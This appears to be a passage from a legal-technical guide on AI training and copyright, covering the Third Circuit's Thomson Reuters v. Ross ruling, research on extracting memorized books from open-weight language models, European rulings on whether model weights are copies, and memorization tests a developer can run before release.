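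Buying a book does not help a developer against a claim of market dilution. A model trained on a purchased novel can write as many competing novels as a model trained on a pirated one, and the few dollars paid to a secondhand shop do not make up for the author's lost readers. A developer that bought its copies can argue that its case is different if Judge Stein rules against OpenAI because of where it got its books, but not if he rules against OpenAI because of dilution.

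## When training infringes although the product shows none of the copied text

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that Ross's training was not fair use, even though the legal research startup's search tool could only return passages from public court opinions. Developers often defend training by pointing out that their products do not show users the works they copied, and Ross had an unusually good version of this defense. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the decision was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

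### Ross's 25,000 memos

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service that many American lawyers use to find court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each one. A lawyer who clicks on a headnote goes to the passage it summarizes.

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a contest to solve problems with IBM's Watson computer. They wanted to let lawyers ask questions in ordinary language instead of searching for keywords. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained that Ross already had about ten million opinions. It needed examples to teach its software which passages answered which questions.

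Ross first tried to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (Levi, Feirman and colleagues, 2025). Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal services company with access to Westlaw. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with one legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions.

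Suppose a headnote read, "A landlord who regularly accepts late rent waives the right to evict for one late payment." A memo writer could turn this into "Does a landlord who regularly accepts late rent waive the right to evict for one late payment?" The writer would usually label the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote as "great." After training on thousands of such memos, Ross's tool could find passages for questions that were not in the memos. A lawyer who asked it about late rent would see a judge's words, not the headnote or the memo.

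Ross therefore took from Westlaw both the wording of the questions and the editors' judgment about which passage supported each point. The courts found that copying the wording was infringement. The editors' judgment was probably more useful to a search engine, but it is closer to a fact about the opinion, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

### How the judge counted the copied headnotes

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, ruled in 2023 that a jury had to decide most of the issues, including fair use. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of the case.

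To find infringement, Judge Bibas had to rule out the possibility that a memo question resembled a headnote only because both followed the same public court opinion. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. The judge compared the three texts for each one and decided that, for 2,243 of them, no reasonable juror could doubt that the question's writer had copied the headnote. He did not think he needed an expert for this because he was himself "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes", as Frankfurt Kurnit quotes him.

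That is about four-fifths of the batch he examined, but it is small compared with the 25,000 memos. It is the number of headnotes on which Thomson Reuters won without a trial, not an estimate of everything Ross's contractors copied. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that the contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for their copying. It argued that copyright did not protect the headnotes and that, if it did, the copying was fair use.

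### Originality and merger

Both arguments about copyright in the headnotes start from how editors write them. The editors have much less freedom than a novelist. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep each headnote under 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's language, since a headnote that misstates the law is useless.

The Third Circuit nevertheless found that the headnotes met the low standard for originality that the Supreme Court set in *Feist*. Editors choose which legal issue a headnote will cover and which facts to include, and they have to make it understandable to someone who has not read the opinion. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called this "the requisite minimal 'creative spark'", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Judge Bibas had gone further in 2025. He thought that even a headnote copied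 word for word from an opinion could be original because the editor chooses what to cut away, which he compared to a sculptor carving a block of marble.

The main criticism concerns merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect the expression of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the expression would in effect protect the idea. Dave Hansen writes in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes wide access to authors' work, had filed a brief supporting Ross.

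Merger is a serious objection to copyright in a single headnote. An accurate one-sentence statement of the rule about late rent has to mention the landlord, the repeated acceptance, the waiver and the eviction, and rewording it much may change the law it describes. If Thomson Reuters owns the most natural sentence, a rival has to use a worse one to state a rule that belongs to everybody. An editor's skill in choosing the rule doesn't overcome this objection, because it doesn't change the number of ways to state that rule.

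There is a good reply to the merger argument for the headnotes that decided the case. Judge Bibas had picked out those whose wording differed most clearly from the opinions, so the judges who wrote the opinions had already found another way to make the same points. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, also writes its own headnotes for many of the same opinions. But neither fact proves that a brief, accurate statement can take many forms, since an opinion may spend a page on a point that a headnote makes in one sentence. The merger argument seems strong for short headnotes that state a single rule and weaker for those that select and combine facts, a difference that is easy to miss when a court rules on thousands at once.

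Merger would hardly help a developer that copies a novel, since there are many ways to describe a scene such as a quiet harbor. It could help with parts of a chemistry textbook. "Acids donate protons" is close to the only short way to state one definition of an acid, but a page that explains the idea by comparing protons to borrowed umbrellas is the author's expression.

### Why the clean output did not help

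Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only internally, to train a tool whose output did not infringe. The argument was strong because, in *Sega*, the Ninth Circuit had excused Accolade's internal copies of Sega's code partly because Accolade's games did not contain the code.

The Third Circuit judged Ross's training by the product it was meant to build. TechSpot quotes Judge Montgomery-Reeves as calling training "an intermediate step", which "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But Ross took that step to build a legal research platform, and Westlaw's headnotes also help people research the law. She called the use "minimally transformative at best".

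Whether training shares a purpose with the copied text depends on how broadly a court describes that purpose. Lawyers read headnotes, while Ross used them to train its software. These uses have almost nothing in common unless both are described as helping lawyers find the law, in which case they are nearly the same. The court's choice of the broader description has some support in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that a Warhol portrait and the photograph it was based on shared a purpose when both were licensed to magazines to illustrate stories about Prince, although they looked quite different. Sookman (2025) quotes Judge Bibas as applying the same test, under which a commercial use for "very similar purposes" probably counts against the user.

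Judge Bibas also explained that *Sega* did not help Ross because Accolade had to copy to learn how the console worked, and Ross had no such need. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have built its tool from the opinions it already had, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Ross's contractors could have read the opinions and written their own questions, though more slowly. The headnotes saved Ross time, and one witness called them an "easy way" to frame questions.

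Judge Bibas held that the third fair use factor, the amount copied, favored Ross because its users never received a headnote. He found that the second factor also favored Ross, since headnotes are less creative than most writing. But he gave more weight to the first and fourth factors, which both favored Thomson Reuters.

### Two kinds of market harm

Ross's conduct made it easy to prove that the company competed directly with Westlaw. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and charged prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched to it. None of these facts depends on what the tool displayed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

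Competition alone is not enough, though. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, and the Ninth Circuit did not count that against Accolade. A rival that built a better search engine without copying anything could lawfully take all of Westlaw's customers. Thomson Reuters had to connect the competition to the copying, and could do so because the headnotes had helped train the product its customers were switching to.

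The best argument for treating Ross like Accolade is that Ross's customers wanted good search results, which consisted entirely of public judicial opinions, so Ross did not take sales from Westlaw by offering anyone Westlaw's expression. The argument's weakness is that Ross had a free alternative to the copying and Accolade did not.

The other harm was to the market for training data. In its appeal brief, Thomson Reuters (2025) argued that Ross had created a substitute for Westlaw, harmed Thomson Reuters's market for training material and inhibited licensing of Westlaw content. The court accepted that a market for training data existed, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had not sold such licenses to other companies, but the judges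 did not think this disproved the market, because Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI search product, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes.

That fact partly answers the objection, which both San Francisco judges had accepted, that counting lost license fees as harm is circular. Thomson Reuters was using the headnotes as training data, so it didn't invent their training value for the lawsuit. But the objection keeps some force, because Thomson Reuters had refused to license the headnotes to Ross at any price, so it lost an advantage over a rival rather than a license fee. The fair use analysis was supposed to determine whether copyright entitles Thomson Reuters to keep that advantage.

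The court considered the market for training data, but it also found nearly the same purpose and a directly competing product, and it did not say that the market would have been enough without them. Mills therefore goes too far in reading the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

### The building codes in *ASTM v. UpCodes*

Ross had hoped that a different Third Circuit case would help it win. ASTM International writes technical standards for things like building materials. Model building codes refer to these standards, and builders have to follow the standards when a city adopts such a code. UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes, posted some of the standards online without permission. A trial judge refused to order UpCodes to stop while the case continued, and on April 7, 2026 the Third Circuit agreed that the posting was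 probably fair use.

Both sides in the Ross case filed extra briefs about *UpCodes* in May, according to the filings listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, opened the June 11 argument with *UpCodes*. The transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026) shows that he asked the judges to "summarily reverse" because of that April decision. Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the session asking whether Ross had built a market substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

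UpCodes and Ross are comparable up to a point, since both were commercial and both copied privately written material to help people find the law. Anyone could read the copied standards on UpCodes's website, while Ross showed no headnotes. If the visible output decided these cases, Ross would have had the stronger defense.

The difference lies in what each company copied. A builder who wants to obey a code that requires an ASTM standard has to read the standard itself, not a paraphrase. A headnote has no legal force, so a lawyer can obey the law without reading one. In an earlier case, decided in 2023, about a nonprofit that posted the same kind of standards, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the nonprofit was telling people what the law was, whereas the standards bodies wrote the standards to promote good engineering practice. Ross could not describe as large a difference between its purpose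 in copying the headnotes and the purpose they were written for. Sterne Kessler thought the questions in June already showed doubt that a system with the same end function as the original could be fair use.

### A novel and a textbook

*UpCodes* does not help the developer with the secondhand paperback because the novel, unlike the building codes in that case, has not been adopted into law. The ruling against Ross is more relevant, but how relevant depends on what the developer builds.

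Suppose a second developer buys one chemistry textbook and hires graduates to turn its explanations into practice questions. The graduates pair each question with passages from free textbooks and government websites. The developer trains a tutoring program on the pairs, and the program shows students only the free passages. In its advertisements, the developer tells students to skip the $120 textbook.

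| | Ross | Novel in a general model | Textbook in a tutoring product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use of the source | Finding the law | Reading for pleasure | Learning chemistry |
| Main use of the product | Finding the law | Many tasks, from letters to computer code | Learning chemistry |
| Evidence of competition | Advertisements, similar prices, customers who switched | None about this novel | Advertisements against the textbook |
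| Source owner's interest in training data | Trains its own search product on it | Possible licensing, if anyone will pay | Possible licensing or an AI tutor of its own |
| Likely result on the Third Circuit's reasoning | Not fair use, as the court held | Open, with purpose favoring the developer | Probably not fair use |

The tutoring company is in almost the same position as Ross, and it would probably still be liable even though its product shows none of the textbook's text. It could improve its position by having the graduates write questions from the free sources, or from what they already know about chemistry, without the textbook open. Anyone may use facts about acids, and a question that happens to resemble one in the textbook is not a copy if its writer never used the textbook. Keeping drafts would help the company prove this. Judge Bibas's three-way comparison suggests that a court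 might look for questions that follow the textbook's wording more closely than that of the free sources.

It is harder to say whether a general model competes with the books it was trained on. People do not buy it instead of one particular novel, and an author would struggle to find an advertisement or a lost customer like those in the Ross case. But if the developer adds a mode for writing fiction, the novelist will argue that the court should compare the novel with that mode, just as the textbook's publisher would point to a study mode. The Third Circuit did not have to choose which product to consider, because Ross sold only one. A developer that trains once and then sells twenty products can reasonably ask a court to consider all of them, though an author will reply that the other nineteen do not reduce the harm done by the one that competes with the book.

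### Generative models

In a passage that Mills quotes, the judges stressed that Ross's tool "cannot generate original expression". Thomson Reuters had also wanted a narrow ruling, and wrote in its brief, "This is not a generative AI case," according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the reasoning to come up in generative AI cases almost immediately.

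Madigan (2026) argues on behalf of the Copyright Alliance that the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters* should worry generative AI defendants. They have good reason to worry. An appeals court has now rejected the idea that training is a separate, internal use that a court can judge without looking at the product, and it has recognized a market for training data before that market was well established. Only four weeks earlier, the Justice Department had urged the judge in the OpenAI cases to consider training separately from output.

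Generative AI companies can answer that Judges Alsup and Chhabria found training transformative because the models can write new text. A chatbot that drafts a letter uses what it learned from a novel for a different purpose than the novel's. On this view, Ross lost because its tool did one familiar job rather than the thousands of new ones a general model does.

But the ability to generate new text can also make the harm worse. Ross's tool could not produce headnotes, so it could replace Westlaw only as a way of searching. Because a generative model can write a competing novel, a court that considers the product as well as the training may find more to count against the developer than the Third Circuit found against Ross. Whether the ruling helps authors may therefore depend more on the fourth factor than on the first. The Third Circuit did not say whether harm from new works that copy nothing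 counts, the question that divided the two San Francisco judges.

For now the ruling binds only federal trial courts within the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and a company can generally be sued in the state where it is incorporated. An author who likes the ruling may therefore choose to sue there, although the developer can ask the court to move the case.

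### Purchased copies and the request for rehearing

Ross got the headnotes through a contractor, without buying copies, after Thomson Reuters had refused it a license. Thomson Reuters called this bad faith and also accused Ross of tortious interference with contract, which means wrongly causing someone else to break an agreement. A developer that buys a textbook from a shop avoids both complaints.

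Buying the book does not resolve the rest of the case against the developer. In summarizing the decision, Judge Montgomery-Reeves relies on the similar purpose and the competition, and a purchase changes neither. The tutoring company would sell the same product with the same advertisements whether it bought the textbook or borrowed it. A purchase might help in a closer case, especially if a court treats good faith as relevant, but the Third Circuit was not considering a purchased copy and did not decide how much a purchase would matter.

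The decision may also not be final. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that on October 7 Ross asked for three more weeks, until November 3, to seek rehearing by the full court. Thomson Reuters did not object. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has since made the request, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". Federal appeals courts rarely grant such requests, but if the Third Circuit does, it would normally set aside the September opinion and decide the appeal again. Ross could also go to the Supreme Court, normally within 90 days after the Third Circuit has dealt with a timely request for rehearing.

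## Testing whether the model contains the book

Unlike Ross's tool, a model trained on the secondhand paperback can write original text. It may also be able to reproduce parts of the novel, in which case its weights may themselves be a copy of those parts. If they are, a developer that lets the public download the model is distributing copies of a book it bought once, and a court can order infringing copies destroyed. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed without deciding that models memorize books. A developer can test its own model for memorization, and results so far depend heavily on the book and the model.

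### The chance of an exact passage

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text exactly or almost exactly. Extraction means prompting the model to produce the passage and comparing its output with the book. If the output contains a long passage from the book that the prompt did not supply, the model must have memorized it. A failed attempt does not rule out memorization, because a different prompt might have worked.

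A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 50 tokens are about 37 English words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate program picks one. To test a passage from the novel, researchers feed the model the text just before it and look up the probability of the correct next token. They add that token to the prompt, look up the next probability, and continue to the end of the passage. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the model would write all 50 tokens exactly:

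p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The researchers can calculate this without having the model write anything.

Suppose the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.95. The chance of reproducing the passage exactly in one try is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. Over 30 tries, with tokens randomly sampled afresh each time, the chance of at least one exact copy is 1 − (1 − 0.077)³⁰, or about 91%. At 0.90 per token, the chance in one try falls to about 0.5%.

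| Probability of each correct token | Exact passage in one try | At least one exact passage in 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 91% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 0.50 | About 1 in a quadrillion | Practically none |

Real probabilities vary from token to token, so the right average is the geometric mean, the number that would give the same product if all 50 tokens had that probability. An ordinary average can be misleadingly high. If a model gives 49 tokens a probability of 0.99 and one token a probability of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.97, but the chance of an exact passage is only 0.6%. A single misprint in the developer's paperback could produce one such improbable token and make a well-memorized passage look hard to extract.

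Extracting a low-probability passage also does not always take hundreds of tries. Instead of picking tokens at random, a program can search for the most probable continuation as a whole, which gives the same answer every time. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be far more probable than any other continuation, and the search may then find it on the first try.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

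Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, made this calculation for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from the pirated Books3 collection, which Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers chose half at random, and the other half included books by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey*, some very popular titles and some obscure ones.

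The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new passage every ten characters. They used the first 50 tokens of each passage as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. *The Great Gatsby* alone produced about 27,000 tests. They counted a target as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of writing it exactly.

That threshold sounds low, so the researchers checked whether a model could reach it by luck. They tested Llama models on novels published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one novel, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It reproduced only famous quotations, such as lines from the King James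 Bible, which it could have learned elsewhere. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the passages that reached the threshold.

Cooper and colleagues scored whole books by coverage, the share of a book's text, measured in characters, that falls inside at least one extracted passage. The table gives coverage for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the Meta case. The 1% columns include passages with at least a 1% chance of exact reproduction, and the 50% columns include only those with at least a 50% chance.

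| Model | Harry Potter, 1% | Harry Potter, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. Most of the 200 books were like *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% even in the large Llama models. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* as well as Harry Potter. In the same model, only about 0.6% of randomly sampled passages from Books3 reached the threshold. A developer could accurately cite that average in court while distributing a model that contains nearly all of *1984*.

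Two models of similar size can also differ greatly on one book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in a model from Alibaba and 4% in one from DeepSeek. Larger models usually memorized more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones. Repetition in the training data also matters. Many websites quote the same few passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and several companies' models had memorized those passages. A popular novel may therefore end up in the weights even if the developer scanned only one copy.

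Cooper and colleagues think this variation makes class actions by authors a poor fit for claims about memorization, because the result for one book does little to predict the result for another, even when the same author wrote both.

The researchers also tried to recover a whole book by giving Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of Harry Potter and having it continue from its own output. A program supplied the chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting or in British versus American spelling.

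In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) report trying the same procedure on *Sandman Slim*. The model wrote a new story instead of reproducing Kadrey's text. The story named the book's hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt. The model had therefore learned some facts about the novel, but it had not retained the sentences in a form that the procedure could recover.

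Lemley and Cooper also cite a January 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that several commercial models could reproduce large parts of some copyrighted books nearly word for word.

### Short matches and prompts that give away the answer

Authors and their lawyers are now looking for this kind of evidence, and some of it is weak. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. That study's headline result was that modified versions of commercial models could reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of a book.

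Cooper objects that the study counted matches as short as five words, when researchers in the field normally require at least 50 tokens. A phrase like "Two cups on the table", an invented example, could appear in many novels. For each book, the study generated about 100 times as much text as the book contained, which gave short phrases many chances to match, then combined the matches into one score. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, it reported coverage between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

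The prompts were also a problem because each contained a detailed summary of the passage the model was supposed to reproduce. A capable model that is given the characters, the events and their order may produce some of the author's phrases without having memorized any. The researchers removed phrases of five or more words that appeared in both the prompt and the output, but this does not remove phrases the model formed by rearranging the prompt's words.

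The study did not test the models on books they could not have seen, which would have shown how much of the score came from these effects. For comparison, the researchers modified GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, using invented stories instead of real novels. That version still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they described as near zero. Cooper reasonably objects that 19.4% cannot be near zero in a comparison and also count as a fifth of a book in the main results.

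These flaws affect the study's coverage score, but Cooper accepts that the study also contains genuine extraction, including unbroken runs of hundreds of words.

Even a valid extraction result does not show that anyone would use the model instead of buying the book. Cooper estimates that generating the text for 81 books with one of the three models cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. Someone who paid that would get scattered fragments and would need the book to put them in order. A court would have to consider market harm from lost sales separately, with different evidence.

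### Whether memorized text is a copy

The statutory definition of a copy covers text that people can recover only with a machine. Courts in the United States have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper say these courts have not yet decided whether weights that hold a memorized book are a copy of that book. The Copyright Office thinks such weights can be a copy, because the weights and whatever they contain are stable.

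Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide whether a model contains a work by how easily someone can extract the text. Under their test, the model contains a copy only if extraction takes relatively little effort. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, previously represented developers in cases including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but the test does not always favor developers. He and Cooper conclude that Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel but, as far as current methods can detect, does not contain *Sandman Slim*.

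A model's weights could still contain a copy of a book even though nobody can point to the numbers that hold chapter one. A hard drive stores a novel as a magnetic pattern that nobody can read directly, and a compressed photograph is a copy even though the compression has discarded some detail. The harder problem is that a model may write a passage from the book on one try and something else on the next, while a compressed file opens the same way every time.

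Lemley and Cooper think a model's weights probably do not contain a copy of a passage from the novel if the passage comes out only once in a thousand tries and no search method does better. If the one matching output were already in the model, the 999 others would seem to be there too, and the model would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They compare the model to Microsoft Word, which has every letter needed to write Harry Potter but does not contain the book.

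The comparison with Word is weaker than it looks, because Word does not make Rowling's sentences any more likely than other sentences of the same length. A model that writes a 50-token passage once in a thousand tries makes that passage vastly more likely than chance would. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this difference but still think the law would treat such a model as holding the ingredients of the passage, not the passage itself.

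They also accept that, under their test, a file that was not a copy in March could become one in September because somebody published a new search method. The weights of a released model do not change, but researchers keep finding better ways to extract text from them. A developer can fairly object that it cannot know on the day of release whether the file infringes. A copyright owner can answer that the text was in the weights all along, and that section 101 defines a machine as one "now known or later developed". The copyright owner has the better reading of the statute, but the developer has a good argument against high damages for copying it could not have detected.

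*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that extracting text from a model doesn't show that the model contains a copy of it. The paper counts a PDF as a copy because ordinary software can open it without knowing what is inside, whereas a researcher extracting text usually has to supply some of it, as when Cooper and colleagues used text from *The Great Gatsby* to obtain more of the book. An encrypted PDF holds all the information in the original, but the paper says it is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key. The paper also compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain activity, which doesn't prove that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

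Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate program produces the picture in the brain-scan experiments, whereas the model itself generates the extracted text. A prompt affects whether memorized text appears in the output, not whether it was already in the weights. The tests on books published after the models were trained support them, since prompts of the same kind produced almost none of those books' text.

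The objection about prior knowledge is strongest for scattered passages. Anyone recovering a book from 50-token prompts would already need about half of it, and Cooper and colleagues agree that nobody would realistically pirate a book that way. The objection is weakest for Harry Potter, because a few opening words were enough to recover nearly the whole novel.

Haviv and colleagues add that a user has to take deliberate steps to obtain the text. They rely on *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), in which the Second Circuit held that customers of a remote recording service made the copies when they chose which programs to record. This is a good argument about who is responsible for an output, but it is less helpful on the status of the weights, which the developer created before any user typed a prompt. The developer could still argue that it never chose to retain any particular book,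 and Lemley and Cooper think a court might accept that.

Haviv and colleagues want courts to judge a model by what it produces, not by what its weights encode. Lemley and Cooper would also prefer that rule, but doubt that it is current American law, because a copy from which someone could reproduce a work counts even if nobody ever does.

If a court finds a copy in the weights, the developer can still argue that the copying is too trivial to count, most obviously when the model has memorized only a short passage. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this defense to longer passages that users cannot practically access, though they admit that no court has done so. The developer can also claim fair use, for much the same reasons that may excuse the training. That claim is stronger if the memorized text only helps the model write new things and never appears in its output.

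### Munich and London

European courts were the first to rule on whether a model contains the works it was trained on, and they gave different answers within a week of each other. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learn from the training data as a whole and do not store particular texts.

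The judges compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's output and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. They concluded that the weights contained the lyrics and that this was reproduction under European Union law, which covers copying "by any means and in any form". The weights counted as a copy even though they consist of probabilities, because a person could perceive the lyrics with technical help. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. OpenAI appealed, and Lemley and Cooper described the appeal as pending in 2026.

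The same court took this view again in a case against Suno, which makes a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy. They also found that offering the model communicated the songs to the public. For a developer that plans to release its weights, this may be more worrying than the finding on memorization.

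In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claims about training and output, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. Its remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".

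Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim on November 4, 2025. According to the law firm CMS, she accepted that a model could be an "article" even though it is not a physical object. But she found that an article is an infringing copy only if it contains a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's finished weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty did win a narrow trademark ruling over some images that Stable Diffusion had generated with Getty's watermark. But a watermark that appears on many training images is far easier to memorize than any one of the photographs.

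A court could accept the results of both decisions by holding that a model contains only the works it has demonstrably memorized, which is close to what Lemley and Cooper expect in the United States. GEMA proved that the model had output particular lyrics, while the London court made no comparable finding about a particular photograph. The decisions still differ in how they describe a model. The Munich judges treated weights as one more format for storing a work, while the London judge emphasized that weights do not store works at all.

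The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, published by The National Archives, the judge wrote that the appeal had "a real prospect of success" and raised a new question about how the statute applies to AI models. The case has since gone to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The judge's earlier decision stands unless that court reverses it.

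Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty argues on appeal that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. The agency relies on a provision covering imported articles whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the United Kingdom. If Getty wins, a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy even if nobody can extract a single work from it, so a test showing little or no memorization would not defeat the claim.

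### What to measure before release

The developer should test for the novel itself, using the exact weights it plans to release. An average over all its training books is not enough, since the average for Llama 3.1 70B was a poor guide to how much of *1984* the model contained.

The developer should calculate coverage at several probabilities and prompt lengths. For *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The developer should then give the model the novel's opening line and record the longest passage of output that follows the book. The comparison should allow for small changes, because a program that requires exact matches would end the passage at a single American spelling.

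The developer should compare these results with results for similar books published after the training data ended, ideally by the same author. The developer should also exclude the copyright page and any quotations from other works, which a model may have learned elsewhere. If the public will use the model only through a website, it is worth testing the whole service as well, including any filter that blocks long quotations. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without that filter, so the developer cannot rely on it for an open release.

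Matching words will not catch every problem. Haviv and colleagues point out that a novel's characters and plot can be protected separately from its text, and that an image model can draw a recognizable Super Mario without reproducing any picture from its training data. They recommend asking whether an output resembles the protected parts of a work, whether the resemblance persists across different prompts, and whether it would have arisen without access to the work. A coverage score doesn't measure these things, so a lawyer would have to judge some of the results.

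The testing takes a lot of computing. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments in 394 days of processor time, or about three hours for each pairing of a book with a model. At that rate, testing a model for a million books would take roughly 130,000 days on one chip. Lemley and Cooper consider it infeasible to test every work in a training set. It clearly is for a university, but a company with 100,000 comparable chips could test a million books in a day or two, at least on a model of similar size. A smaller developer could start with popular books and those that appear more than once in its training data.

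A developer should test for the book early. Removing duplicate texts before training reduces memorization, but Lemley and Cooper warn that removing a book from a finished model is very difficult and perhaps impossible. A developer that finds the novel in its weights the week before release may have to license it, rely on a fair use defense or train the model again.

A low score is useful evidence that the weights do not hold the novel in a form that people can easily recover, but it does not prove that they hold none of it. Cooper and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, and later methods have found nearly exact passages that earlier ones missed. A low score also does not show that the developer never copied the book, since *Sandman Slim* scored below 0.4% in models trained on it.

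## Publishing facts, statistics, summaries and model weights taken from the book

Besides the model, the developer could publish other things made from the scanned novel, such as the word-frequency table, a search index, a plot summary, quiz questions or the scan itself. Whether the law permits each one depends mostly on how much of the novelist's expression reaches the public. The examples in the table below are invented and start with those that carry the least expression.

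| What the developer publishes | Example | The novelist's expression in it |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | "harbor", 212 times | None |
| Facts about the book | 318 pages, published in 1994 | None |
| Search results with short extracts | Three lines around "harbor" on page 40 | A few lines at a time |
| A quiz, reference guide or plot summary | "The harbormaster hides the ledger in the chapel" | Invented people and events, sometimes whole sentences |
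| Answers from a hosted model | A letter, a joke or a page of the novel | Usually none, if filters catch the exceptions |
| Open weights | A file that anyone can download | Whatever the model memorized, with no filter |
| The scan | Every page | All of it |

### A search that showed only page numbers

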